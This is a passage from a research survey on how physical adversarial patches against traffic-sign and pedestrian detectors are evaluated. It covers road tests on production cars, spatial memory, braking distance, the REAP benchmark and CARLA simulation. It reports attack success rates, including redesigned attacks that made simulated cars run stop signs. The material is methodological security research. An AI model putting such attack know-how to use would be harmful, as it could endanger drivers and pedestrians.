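About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap. This consistency across speeds, lane positions and hours of the day is the strongest part of the result. The 40% rate covers only signs that had already passed two rounds of selection, so it is a poor measure of how often the method works in general.

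Success rates also depend on scoring. Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as a failure when the car reported nothing, because ignoring an altered sign is a reasonable response. In a test of hiding attacks, the same response would count as a success. The researchers could not explain the freeze without access to the software.

### Four cars and 30 combinations

Wang and colleagues tested three published attacks on four production car models and found a much lower success rate. They made the patches using two surrogate models and drove the cars at 5 mph on a rooftop in measured sunlight. They did three runs for each combination of attack, surrogate, car and sign type.

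The 2 successes in 30 combinations are a success rate of 6.67%, compared with the published average of 51.6%. Some attacks can therefore be completely reliable against a particular function of a particular car, but that reliability does not carry over to other cars.

Three runs are too few to measure the success rate of any one combination, but the 30 combinations together give much stronger evidence. If every attack had succeeded at its published average rate of 51.6%, only three or four of the 30 combinations (about 11%) would have failed all three runs by chance, but 28 did.

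However, the two averages measure different things. The original papers mostly counted single frames on research models, which the attackers could often inspect. The car test counted whole drives past a sign, on unknown models. The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% therefore reflects both poor transfer between models and everything the car does after detection.

### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues suspected that one of these later steps was memory, so they let a car detect a sign, then hid the sign and checked whether the car still displayed it. Three of the four cars did, and the memory lasted for 60 seconds. The cars could not have taken the sign from a map, because the testers had put it up.

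The team calls this spatial memorisation. Ordinary tracking usually drops an object after it has been out of view for a number of frames, but a car with spatial memorisation keeps the sign in memory until it has passed the sign's location, even if it never detects the sign again.

This makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. Suppose the car has $n$ chances to detect a sign during its approach, the attack fools it at each chance with probability $p$, and the chances are independent. Suppose also that a single detection is enough for the car to store the sign. A hiding attack then has to work every time, while an appearing attack has to work only once:

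$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^n \qquad\qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-p)^n$$

The table shows the results for ten chances.

| Success at each chance | Hiding attack over the approach | Appearing attack over the approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost 0% | 10% |
| 10% | almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |

A hiding attack that works in 90% of frames would look excellent in most papers but fail on about two approaches out of three, while an appearing attack would succeed on about two approaches out of three even if it worked in only 10% of frames.

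Real frames are not independent, as the previous section explained. If all ten chances had the same outcome, both kinds of attack would succeed with probability $p$. With partly correlated frames, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance would succeed on between 35% and 90% of approaches.

The rule for storing a sign matters just as much. If the car needs two detections before it stores a sign, the hiding attack in the example succeeds 74% of the time instead of 35%, and the appearing attack 26% instead of 65%. A tester who doesn't know the rule therefore cannot calculate the car's behaviour from frame results and has to measure it on the car.

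### Scoring an approach instead of a frame

Wang and colleagues propose two metrics that account for spatial memory, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. Both measure an attack's success against the whole system. The team used them to re-examine existing attacks and made seven observations, some of which contradict claims in earlier papers.

It is easy to see why. The chance of fooling a detector changes with distance, so the two formulas become products over the whole approach:

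$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad\qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

A hiding attack is now limited by the distance at which it works worst. If the detector always finds the sign at one distance, the product is zero, however well the attack works at other distances. An average over frames does not show this.

In the drive-by tests by Eykholt and colleagues, for example, abstract stickers made the classifier give the attackers' label in 84.8% of the sampled frames, but not in the other 15.2%. If the classifier read "Stop" in even one of those remaining frames, early enough to brake, a car that stored a sign after one correct reading would have recorded the stop sign in time. It might also have stored the false speed limit from the other frames. Its response would then depend on how it resolves the conflict, which nobody can learn by testing the classifier alone.

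The car's memory of earlier signs can also spoil a test. If the tester drives past the clean sign and then repeats the drive with a patch, the car may display the sign it stored on the first drive, and a successful hiding attack will look like a failure. A false sign stored on one drive can also make an appearing attack seem to work on the next. Clearing the memory between drives avoids both errors.

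### From a missed sign to a missed stop

Displaying the wrong sign is different from running a stop sign. Largely the same team had studied the latter in 2023, in the stop-sign study described earlier. Wang and colleagues simulated a car approaching a stop sign and randomly removed detections of the sign at the rates they had measured in video of printed signs, filmed from the driving lane of a real road. The remaining detections went to a standard tracker, followed by a route planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and a speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

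Five pairings of a published attack with a detector had an average frame-level attack success rate of about 45%. In ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, none of the attacks made the car cross the stop line in cases where it stopped properly for the clean sign.

Braking distance explains most of this. A car that travels at speed $v$ and brakes at a constant rate $a$ stops after

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

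A car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 10 m to stop from 25 mph, 15 m from 30 mph and 20 m from 35 mph. To cause a violation, an attack has to keep the stop sign out of the tracker until the car is within this braking distance. Hiding the sign only at 5 m has no effect, because by then the car is already braking or can no longer stop in time. One attack on YOLOv3 hid the sign at distances beyond 20 m, but the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 m, just before a car at 30 mph has to brake.

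Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the distances that matter, from where the detector first finds the clean sign down to the braking distance. They also matched the sign sizes used in optimisation to those a moving camera records. The table shows the effect, excluding speeds at which the car sometimes ran even the clean sign.

| Detector | Speed | Violations, original attack | Violations, redesigned attack | Overall ASR, original | Overall ASR, redesigned |
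|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% | 71.2% | 87.8% |
| YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% | 53.3% | 70.4% |
| YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% | 53.3% | 70.4% |
| YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% | 41.0% | 62.3% |
| YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% | 41.0% | 62.3% |
| YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% | 41.0% | 62.3% |

The 10% for YOLOv5 at 25 mph comes from a variant with an extra smoothness penalty; without it, the redesigned attack caused no violations at that speed.

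A higher frame-level ASR does not necessarily mean more violations. The original attack on YOLOv2 never made the car run the stop sign, while the redesigned attack on YOLOv5 had a lower ASR but made the car run it every time at 35 mph. The success rate within the critical stretch predicts violations better. For YOLOv5, that rate rose from 26.6% to 57.4%.

The result for the original attacks does not hold for every object. When the same team simulated a published T-shirt attack that hides pedestrians, the unmodified version led to a collision in 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. The redesigned version raised this to 82%.

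### How much the driving software matters

Trackers differ in how many consecutive detections they need before they follow an object, and how many consecutive misses they allow before they drop it. Apollo uses four detections and six misses, and Autoware, another open-source driving system, uses three and five. A tracker from a research paper allows 40 misses. Wang and colleagues tested the attacks on YOLOv5 with all three trackers' settings at 35 mph. With hard braking at 6 m/s², the original attack never caused a violation. With gentler braking at 3.4 m/s², it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's settings and 50% with Autoware's.

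These two figures need to be compared with a baseline for a clean sign. Braking at 3.4 m/s², the car needs 36 m to stop, and YOLOv5 detected even the clean sign in only a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 m. Some of the violations may therefore result from the detector's ordinary failures.

Two simplifications bias the simulation's results in opposite directions. First, the simulation decides separately for each frame whether the detector misses the sign. Real misses tend to come in runs, which makes a tracker more likely to drop the sign. With a 50% miss rate, the detector would miss the sign in all of six given frames only 1.6% of the time if misses were independent, but more often if they cluster. The 0% results may therefore understate the risk.

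Second, the simulated car has no spatial memory. The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 hid the sign in 93.4% of frames at 20 to 25 m and 99.7% at 25 to 30 m. At 35 mph, a 20-frame-per-second camera records about six frames in each of these ranges. Assuming independent frames, a car that stored the sign after one detection would miss it across both ranges about 65% of the time. The simulated car failed to stop at the sign in every run.

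*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) tests OpenPilot with further safeguards, namely automatic emergency braking, collision warnings and a simulated driver. Even without an attack, OpenPilot sometimes did not brake hard until it was very close to the car ahead. Vehicle tests therefore need clean runs for the same reason that photographic tests do.

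### The same gap on a real car

Tests on a full-size car confirm that model errors predict driving failures poorly, although this has not yet been confirmed for patches. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) drove a Volkswagen Passat at 20 km/h along a city street with parked cars. Their software applied effects such as rain, blur and false colours to the live camera images before a research model used them to steer. The researchers had first used recordings to measure how much each effect changed the model's steering.

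Some disturbances that changed the steering a lot did no visible harm on the road. Simulated raindrops had an average squared steering error of 0.80, but the car still completed the route at the highest severity. A filter that removes the coarse structure of the image had an error of only 0.10, but at the highest severity the run ended after 96% of the route in what the team classed as a collision.

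They found the same mismatch in a second driving system, which detects obstacles with a laser scanner. Two ways of thinning out the scanner's data left 74% and 75% of the original detections. The car completed the route under one method at full severity, but collided at two of the other method's three severity levels. The team noticed that vehicles briefly vanished from the detections and reappeared, which an average over frames does not show.

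The study does not test patches on objects, and its 119 runs on the car cover so many disturbances and severity levels that few combinations can have been repeated. Any single outcome could be due to chance, but the overall pattern appears in more than one or two cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the 2023 stop-sign study and cites that study's result as a main reason for closed-loop tests on real hardware.

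### Commercial cars since 2024

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a much higher success rate on production cars. Ma, Wang and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or street art but that detectors classify as traffic signs. They tested cars from two major brands, one with a false 5 km/h speed limit sign and the other with a false "Children Crossing" sign. They placed the pictures in front of the car or to the side and drove past ten times in each scenario on a sunny afternoon, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. After each run they moved the car away and checked that its memory was clear.

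The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. This fits the prediction that spatial memory helps appearing attacks but doesn't prove it, because the new patterns also transfer better between models. In digital tests on eight detectors, they succeeded in 82.7% of cases on average, compared with 17.0% for an older appearing attack, which rarely worked on any model except the one used to make it. Testing both attacks on the same cars would help separate the two explanations.

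The pictures may also work partly because they look like signs. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the pictures contained a real sign. A useful control would be an ordinary picture with the same outline and colours, placed in the same position.

An appearing attack also has to work early enough to affect braking. In a simulated drive, Ma and colleagues' picture made the car stop needlessly in all ten runs, while the older attacks never did. The team attributes this to range, since YOLOv3 recognised their printed picture from up to 30 m away but the older one from only about 15 m. The formula for appearing attacks is therefore a better description of what a car displays than of how it brakes.

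Other recent work involves commercial cars without measuring how their own systems respond:

- *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) describes a Tesla Model Y as the victim's vehicle, but a dash camera in the car sent video to a separate computer, which ran the sign-recognition models. Attacks that hid a sign with fluorescent ink fooled YOLOv3 in 91.6% of frames at 200 lux and 31.5% at 3,000 lux, about a tenth of the sunlight in the rooftop tests.
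- In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), the test camera was a phone inside a car moving at about 7 km/h. The detector found a pedestrian who held blank paper but missed the same person with a printed patch. The blank paper is a good control, but the car served only to carry the phone.
- Liu and colleagues list Tesla, Xiaomi, XPENG and Luxeed cars among those their mixed-reality platform can test, but give no attack success rates for them. The platform can record every time a human driver takes over, which would be a useful outcome to report.

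To tell whether a trial tested the car itself, the reader therefore needs to know which camera took the pictures and which computer ran the model, as well as which car was used.

### Limits of tests on real cars

A successful attack on a moving car can cause a crash, so teams use test tracks, rooftops and closed roads. These places have few other signs and little traffic. They also lack the map data that might help a car on a public road. An attack that hides a temporary sign in a rooftop test might fail on a permanent sign that is already in the car's map.

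**Speed.** Low speeds make tests safer but affect how often attacks succeed. Between 40 and 5 m from a sign, a 20-frame-per-second camera records about 310 frames at 5 mph and only 45 at 35 mph. The slower car has seven times as many chances to detect the sign, which makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier than at road speed. The rooftop results may therefore underestimate how well hiding attacks work on the road. A car at 5 mph needs less than half a metre to stop, so a test at that speed provides almost no evidence of whether it would brake in time at road speed.

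**Closed systems.** A tester who sees only the dashboard cannot tell whether an attack failed at the detector, the tracker, the memory, the map or the display. Reading the CAN bus gives exact times and avoids observer error, but still shows only the final output. Systems also differ in the signs they support. One car in Ma and colleagues' test could not recognise stop signs, so every attack on a stop sign would have seemed to hide it. The first runs should therefore always use a clean sign.

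Researchers usually tell a manufacturer about a weakness before publishing it, to leave time for a fix. Ma and colleagues hid anything in their pictures that might identify the vehicles' brands. Hiding the brands protects drivers but prevents other teams from repeating the test on the same model.

**Software updates.** A manufacturer's update can change a car's sign recognition overnight, sometimes without the owner noticing. A result applies to one software version, so the tester should record the version and turn off automatic updates where the car allows it. If an update arrives during a trial, the tester has to rerun the clean sign and at least one earlier attack before comparing new results with old ones.

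## Inserting patches into photographs of real signs

Physical trials cover few signs, but a tester can digitally insert a pattern onto thousands of signs in a day. REAP, the benchmark by Hingun and colleagues, does this with 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 photographs from Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street scenes from around the world. A full run takes about five hours on one graphics card.

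The benchmark has two versions. The main one sorts common signs into 100 classes, while REAP-S sorts them into 11 classes by shape and size. Before August 2023, the paper used the name REAP for the 11-class version, so scores quoted from different editions may not be comparable.

### From outline to patched photograph

Vistas supplies a mask for each sign, marking the pixels that belong to it. REAP then takes these steps:

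1. Trace the outline of the mask and remove any dents, which usually come from branches or labelling errors.
2. Fit an ellipse to the outline. If the fit is poor, the sign is not round, so fit a polygon instead.
3. Compare the shape with the class that a separate sign classifier predicts, and send any mismatch to a person.
4. Take four keypoints, which are corners of the polygon or the ends of the ellipse's two axes.
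5. Compute the perspective transform that maps a standard front view of the sign onto those keypoints.
6. Estimate the contrast $\alpha$ and brightness $\beta$ of the sign in the photograph.
7. Change the patch's colours from $P$ to $\alpha P + \beta$, warp the patch with the transform and blend it into the photograph.
8. Run the detector on the clean and patched photographs.

The team also checked every annotation by eye.

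A perspective transform sends a point $(u, v)$ on the flat sign to a point $(x, y)$ in the photograph:

$$x = \frac{au + bv + c}{gu + hv + 1} \qquad\qquad y = \frac{du + ev + f}{gu + hv + 1}$$

Each keypoint provides two equations, so four keypoints determine all eight unknowns. A triangular sign has only three corners, so REAP uses an affine transform for these signs, in which $g$ and $h$ are zero. This transform can rotate, stretch and slant the patch but cannot make the far side smaller than the near side. The resulting error is usually small. From 10 m away, a 0.75 m sign turned by 45 degrees looks about 5% taller at its near edge than at its far edge. From 30 m, the difference is about 2%.

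Every rendering operation is differentiable, so an optimiser can calculate how changing the patch's colours alters the finished photograph. An attacker can therefore tune the patch on photographs of real street scenes.

### Matching the light

REAP pools the red, green and blue values of all the sign's pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, and sets $\beta$ to the 20th percentile. The contrast $\alpha$ is the 80th percentile minus the 20th. If these percentiles are 0.55 and 0.15 for a stop sign in the shade, then $\alpha = 0.40$ and $\beta = 0.15$, so a white area of the patch becomes a grey of 0.55 and a black area becomes 0.15.

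This method is fast, but it has several limits:

- It applies the same two numbers to the whole sign, so it cannot draw a shadow edge or a spot of glare across the patch.
- It treats all three colour channels alike, so it cannot reproduce coloured light, such as a sunset.
- It keeps every value between the two percentiles, so the patch never overexposes, even in a photograph where a real print would.
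- On a white sign whose dark lettering fills less than a fifth of the surface, both percentiles fall within the white. The formula then gives a contrast close to zero, and the patch comes out almost uniformly pale.

An indoor experiment in *Breaking the Illusion* shows why overexposure and coloured light matter. The researchers put a printed patch among everyday objects, varied its angle and the lighting, and imitated each change digitally. Tilting the patch had a similar effect in both versions, but changing the lighting did not. With the camera's exposure fixed, the printed patch stopped working once the room was bright enough to overexpose the picture, while the digital patch worked at every brightness.

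They also lit the scene with a coloured lamp. In one case, the detector's mean average precision (mAP), the mean of its average precision across all classes, was 0.40 with the printed patch and 0.14 with the closest digital imitation. The digital test therefore made the patch look much stronger than it was. A small neural network trained on only 23 photographs had chosen the imitation's colour settings, so a better model might narrow the gap.

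### Patch size in inches

REAP specifies patch sizes in inches, using one 10 × 10 patch, one 10 × 20 patch, or two 10 × 20 patches. A photograph doesn't show a sign's real size, so Hingun and colleagues assume one size for each of the 11 shapes, taken from the US guideline for expressways. They assume stop signs are 36 inches, although US stop signs also come in 24 and 48 inches and many of the photographs are from other countries.

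The program draws a 10-inch patch at 10/36, or 28%, of the stop sign's width. If the sign was really 24 inches wide, that is equivalent to a 6.7-inch patch, and if it was 48 inches wide, it is equivalent to a 13.3-inch patch. To repeat a REAP test with a printed patch, the tester should match the patch's share of the sign's width instead of its size in inches. On the 0.75 m stop sign used in earlier examples, the printed patch would be 21 cm wide.

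### The check against 44 pairs of photographs

To check their rendering, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 real signs, one from each class, in four scenes with different lighting, each time with and without a printed patch. They then rendered the patch into each clean photograph and compared the result with the photograph of the real patch.

| Part of the rendering | Method | Error, mean ± standard deviation |
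|---|---|---|
| Corner positions, in pixels | Move and scale only | 1.72 ± 1.19 |
| | Affine | 1.35 ± 0.49 |
| | Perspective | 1.13 ± 0.41 |
| Pixel values, from 0 to 1 | Percentiles, as described above | 0.110 ± 0.034 |
| | Polynomial curve fitted to the sign's colours | 0.113 ± 0.037 |
| | Matching the mean and spread of brightness (HSV) | 0.117 ± 0.035 |
| | The same, in another colour space (LAB) | 0.184 ± 0.062 |

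The perspective transform was the most accurate, as expected. The best lighting method still had an error of 11% of the full brightness range, and the three best were nearly tied.

Methods with similar pixel errors can have different effects on a detector. Matching the mean and spread of brightness gave almost the same pixel error as the percentile method, but Faster R-CNN's mAP under attack was 49.0% with mean-and-spread matching and 53.2% with the percentile method. Using the 5th and 95th percentiles instead of the 20th and 80th gives the patch more contrast, and lowered the mAP of another detector, YOLOF, from 47.4% to 41.7%.

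The check measures only corners and colours, so it cannot confirm that a detector responds to the rendered patch as it would to the printed one. Running the detectors on both pictures of each pair would test this directly. The researchers marked the keypoints in these photographs by hand, so the errors do not include mistakes in automatic outline fitting.

### Synthetic and realistic results

The main experiment used three detectors: Faster R-CNN, the one-stage YOLOF and the transformer-based DINO. The attacker had full access to each detector and made one patch per sign class, using a few photographs set aside for the purpose. REAP then applied that patch to the remaining signs of the class. The attack counted as a success if the detector missed the patched sign or misclassified it.

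For comparison, the team built a synthetic test like those in many earlier papers. It pastes a standard drawing of a sign at a random place in a street photograph and rotates it by up to 15 degrees, without adjusting it to match the photograph's lighting. The team set the detectors' confidence thresholds so that about the same share of clean signs went undetected in both tests. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) on the 11-class version.

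| Patch | Test | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 in | Synthetic | 73.1% | 88.6% | 56.9% |
| | Realistic | 39.2% | 38.9% | 28.0% |
| 10 × 20 in | Synthetic | 88.3% | 91.1% | 72.6% |
| | Realistic | 56.1% | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 in | Synthetic | 99.6% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| | Realistic | 82.0% | 86.1% | 83.5% |

The synthetic test gave a higher ASR in every case. The gap narrowed for the largest patches, which cover about 37% of a 36-inch stop sign and 72% of the smallest square signs.

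These averages give each class equal weight, although round signs make up more than half of the dataset. With the smallest patch, only 26.2% of attacks on round signs succeeded against Faster R-CNN. Weighting each class by its number of signs lowers that detector's average from 39.2% to about 32%.

The synthetic test's results also depend on its settings. For many signs, changing only the range of rotations moved the ASR by 20 to 40 points.

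### Lighting, geometry and sign class

Lighting had a much larger effect on the results than geometry. Without the lighting step, mAP under attack fell from 53.2% to 39.3% for Faster R-CNN and from 47.4% to 30.6% for YOLOF. When the researchers kept the lighting step but only moved and scaled the patch, mAP fell only to 49.9% and 46.0%, respectively. The comparison is slightly uneven, because moving and scaling still puts the patch in roughly the right place, while leaving out the lighting step does nothing to match the light.

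Leaving out the lighting step raised the attack success rate by 14 points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF, a little under half the gap between the synthetic and realistic tests. The rest of the gap could come from the photographed signs, their size in the image, or the different images used to make the patches.

Hingun and colleagues conclude that synthetic ASR does not predict realistic ASR, and that even the ranking of sign classes differs between the two. The table shows their results for Faster R-CNN and the 10 × 10 inch patch, leaving out pentagons, the rarest class. The share of the sign covered is calculated from the sizes they assume.

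| Sign shape | Share covered by the patch | Synthetic ASR | Realistic ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small diamond | 18% | 99.9% | 89.1% |
| Square | 18% | 100.0% | 80.1% |
| Triangle | 18% | 99.5% | 65.7% |
| Small rectangle | 23% | 100.0% | 62.0% |
| Medium rectangle | 9% | 50.8% | 34.0% |
| Octagon (stop sign) | 9% | 97.5% | 27.7% |
| Circle | 15% | 98.8% | 26.2% |
| Large rectangle | 6% | 84.8% | 10.2% |
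| Large diamond | 8% | 17.0% | 6.1% |
| Upside-down triangle | 10% | 16.4% | 3.8% |

Some rankings clearly differed between the synthetic and realistic tests. Large rectangles were easier to attack than medium ones in the synthetic test but harder in the realistic one. Attacks on circles and triangles succeeded about equally often on synthetic signs, but in real photographs attacks on triangles succeeded two and a half times as often as attacks on circles.

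Overall, however, the two orders are similar. Their rank correlation (1 would mean an identical order) is about 0.85 in this table and 0.87 for the same classes on YOLOF. The claim about rankings is therefore too strong for these two detectors. The signs that are hardest to attack also ranked as hardest in the synthetic test, but six of the ten classes scored above 97% there, with little difference between them.

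The four classes with the highest realistic ASR are also the four on which the patch covers the most of the sign. Part of the ranking may therefore reflect how much of the sign is hidden, regardless of the patch's pattern. The experiment compared patched signs only with clean ones, so it cannot separate the effect of the pattern from that of hiding part of the sign. A size-matched control would be easy to add, because REAP can render a plain grey square in the same way as a patch.

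### Are patches a smaller threat?

The 2023 paper by Hingun and colleagues suggests that patches may be a smaller threat than researchers had believed, a claim that does not appear in the abstract of the 2022 workshop version. The 2023 paper says that clearly visible patches fool an undefended model on less than 28% of signs, but its table for the 11-class benchmark gives 28.0% to 39.2% for the smallest patch. It also says that missed signs on that benchmark increase by 8 to 12 percentage points, while the table shows 23 to 32. The increase on the 100-class benchmark was 11 to 18 points.

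Stronger attacks might have done better than the one in the main results. The team tried two attack methods with two optimisers each, and reported one of the four combinations in the main results because it worked consistently against defended models. Against the undefended YOLOF, that combination was the weakest, with an ASR of 38.9%. The strongest, an implementation of the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues, reached 48.0%.

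On the 100-class version, the attacker also made each patch from only five photographs, so that enough signs remained for testing. On REAP-S, the attacker had 50 photographs per class, and the patches caused a larger increase in missed signs. The two versions differ in other ways too, so the number of photographs may not explain the larger increase.

REAP applies each class's patch at the same place on every sign, which is another possible weakness because a real attacker could search for the spot where the patch works best. Hingun and colleagues themselves name position as one of the factors with the largest effect. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) points out that most evaluations assume a fixed position.

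Other simplifications make the attacks look stronger than they would be on a road. The attacker could inspect the victim model, and REAP leaves out printing errors, gloss and motion blur. The program inserts a sharp patch even if the photograph is slightly blurred because it was taken from a moving car. In *Breaking the Illusion*, a patch tested with digital blur needed a certain amount of detail to work at all.

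A tester can add some of the missing effects, but the order matters. Colour errors from printing belong before the warp, where *TRAP* applies its measured colour correction. Blur and haze belong after the warp because they affect the patch and the sign together. Woo and Lee note that haze, rain blur or strong light added after insertion can partly mask or smooth the patch.

Synthetic tests greatly overstated what these particular attacks could do, but REAP does not establish how well the best possible patch would work on a real sign.

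### Defences then and now

Hingun and colleagues also tested adversarial training, which means training a detector on images that contain patches. It reduced the realistic ASR of the smallest patch from 39.2% to 5.1% for Faster R-CNN, from 38.9% to 12.7% for YOLOF and from 28.0% to 0.1% for DINO. To look for stronger attacks, they made a separate patch for each sign, knowing exactly how it would appear in the photograph. This raised the ASR against the defended detectors to 16.0% for Faster R-CNN, 28.2% for YOLOF and 2.7% for DINO.

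They treat these rates as an upper bound on what any patch of that size could achieve, which is right in theory. But they ran this attack for only 100 steps instead of the usual 1,000 to save computing time, so a longer run might do better.

On the 100-class version, the defended DINO missed 9.4% of clean signs but only 1.8% of signs with the smallest patch. The team suspects that it had overfitted to the training patches. On REAP-S, it still recognised about a third of the signs even when a patch covered them completely. It may have learned to rely on a sign's outline, or the attack may have failed to find an effective pattern. The team calls its conclusion about robustness tentative and asks for further research.

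These scores come from a 2023 paper that tested detectors and attacks from 2022 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current ones. REAP's rendering method is less dated, but researchers still often use simpler tests. For example, *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) evaluated a new defence on two standard collections of German and US signs. On the German signs, printable patches reduced the accuracy of four undefended classifiers from 96–99.5% to 50–67%, and the defence recovered 2 to 5 percentage points.

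Those figures come from classifiers, so they are not comparable with REAP's, which come from detectors. Each collection's attacks were also generated on one fixed model, so they test transfer to the defended model rather than attacks made directly against it. The comparison covers nine other defences but omits adversarial training, the only defence tested in the REAP paper, because every method had to train only on clean images.

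### One photograph per sign

REAP shows each sign from one position and in one lighting condition. The benchmark can average results over thousands of signs, but it cannot test how one patch's effect changes as a car approaches. Yuan and Zhang make this criticism of both REAP and APRICOT, a dataset of photographed patches. They also found that flat overlays can overstate an attack's success when the sign is viewed up close at a steep angle. They class REAP and APRICOT as real captures, but this is only partly true of REAP, because its patches are added to the photographs digitally.

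Two very different patches can have the same ASR. Suppose a hiding patch succeeds in 39.2% of photographs. It might hide 39.2% of signs throughout the car's approach and never hide the rest. Or it might work on every sign, but only at 39.2% of the moments when the car has a chance to detect it. With ten independent chances, it would then hide a sign throughout the approach only about once in 12,000 drives.

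Resizing a photograph does not accurately reproduce a change in distance from the sign. Enlarging it adds no detail, and shrinking it shrinks the background along with the sign. A real approach also changes the viewing angle. A tester can group the signs by their width in pixels and calculate the attack success rate for each group. This gives a rough idea of the effect of distance, but each group contains different signs in different places.

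Some measures need consecutive frames. *TPatch* (2024), a study of patches that work only when triggered, scores its outdoor drives by the highest success rate over any 150 consecutive frames. Its hiding attacks reached 100% by this measure, but the longest range at which any of its attacks worked was about 6 m. A car travelling at 25 mph would need to start braking for a stop sign before it got that close.

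## Testing in driving and flight simulators

Unlike a photograph, which fixes the camera's position, a simulator computes each frame from a 3D model of the scene, so the tester can put the camera anywhere and repeat an approach as often as necessary. Most of the studies below use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Shrestha and colleagues rendered their aerial images in AirSim, which researchers use mainly for drones. Both run on Unreal Engine, a game engine.

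### How a patch enters the scene

To put a patch on a simulated stop sign, a tester takes these steps:

1. Choose the mesh, the set of triangles that forms the object's surface. A flat sign face needs only a few, while a detailed car may have more than 20,000.
2. Map the patch onto the mesh. Each corner of a triangle has a matching point in a flat picture called the texture, and the renderer stretches the picture between those points. The tester can edit the sign's own texture or add a thin panel in front of it.
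3. Set the material, which determines how glossy the surface is and how much light it reflects.
4. Set the light, including the sun's position, cloud and haze.
5. Set the camera's position, direction, resolution and field of view.
6. Render the frame. The program works out which surface each pixel shows, calculates its colour, and then applies effects such as automatic exposure.

The field of view sets the focal length in pixels:

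$$f = \frac{\text{image width}/2}{\tan(\text{field of view}/2)}$$

A camera with a field of view of 84 degrees and an image 1,280 pixels wide has a focal length of 711 pixels. To match the 1,000-pixel focal length used in earlier sections at the same resolution, the tester would set the field of view to about 65 degrees.

The simulator can alter the patch's pattern. Unreal Engine compresses imported textures by default, and its exposure and colour settings affect the rendered image. Rendering the patch from close up and comparing it with the original file reveals most of these changes.

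CARLA's renderer is not differentiable, so an optimiser cannot calculate how changing a colour in the patch would alter the frame. In *CARLA-GEAR* (2024), Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues work around this by rendering a roadside billboard without a patch and recording the positions of the camera and the billboard. Their program warps the patch into those images during optimisation, much as REAP does with photographs. They then import the finished patch into CARLA and render the test images, so the patch is lit like the rest of the scene.

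Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection*, use two renderers instead. CARLA draws the background, a second, differentiable renderer draws the car, and a mask combines them:

$$\text{final image} = \text{background} \times (1 - \text{mask}) + \text{car} \times \text{mask}$$

They pass the camera's position and the lighting settings from CARLA to the second renderer so the two pictures match. A car pasted this way casts no shadow on the road unless the program adds one.

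### Image sets and closed-loop tests

The simplest way to use a simulator is to render a set of images and then run the victim model on them. The tester chooses the camera positions in advance, so every patch and every model is tested on the same views.

In a closed-loop test, the model drives the simulated car, so a patch that delays braking at frame 40 changes every later frame. The patched and clean runs then no longer produce matched pairs of images, so the tester has to compare whole drives, using measures such as the stop-line violations described in *Testing complete vehicles*. The simulator also has to wait for the model to finish processing each frame. Otherwise, a slow computer gives the car fewer chances to detect a sign, and the result depends on the hardware.

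*Dynamic Deception* (2026) uses both kinds of test on pedestrians in CARLA who wear T-shirts with adversarial patterns. The researchers first test the detector alone, ignoring steering and braking, and then check whether its errors make the simulated car fail. They chose simulation because a physical version would be expensive and could endanger pedestrians.

### Exact repetition and single changes

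In a field trial, the light and the camera's position always shift a little between the clean photograph and the patched one. A simulator can remove these differences. In CARLA-GeAR, every version of a test set starts from the same random seed, which fixes the camera positions and the surrounding cars and pedestrians. The versions differ only in whether the billboard has an optimised patch, a random patch or no patch.

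The program also records the camera's position and the correct label for every pixel, which a field team would have to measure or draw by hand. Generating 50 labeled images took about eight minutes on the researchers' computer.

A tester can also change one factor and keep the rest fixed. If the success rate falls when the sun moves from behind the camera to in front of it, the sun's position is the cause, at least within the simulator.

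Running the same drive 100 times with the same seed should produce the same frames each time, so the runs count as one trial. To measure how much results vary, the tester has to change the seed, the place or the object.

### Four platforms built on CARLA

| Platform | Published | Where the attack goes | Victim models | Comparison images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA-GeAR | 2024 | Nine billboard scenes and the back of a truck | Seven, across four tasks | No patch, random patch |
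| DCI | 2023 | The whole body of one car | Three detectors | The car's original paint |
| CARLA-A3 | 2024 | Stop signs | Object detectors | Clean sign |
| PADetBench | 2024, latest version 2025 | Cars and people, with a small test on traffic signs | 48 detectors | No attack, random noise |

CARLA-GeAR covers the widest range of tasks. It tests object detection (in single images and stereo pairs), segmentation, and depth estimation (the distance to whatever each pixel shows). Each billboard patch is 3.7 × 7.4 m and has 150 × 300 cells, so a cell is about 2.5 cm wide. At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a cell 25 m away fills about one image pixel.

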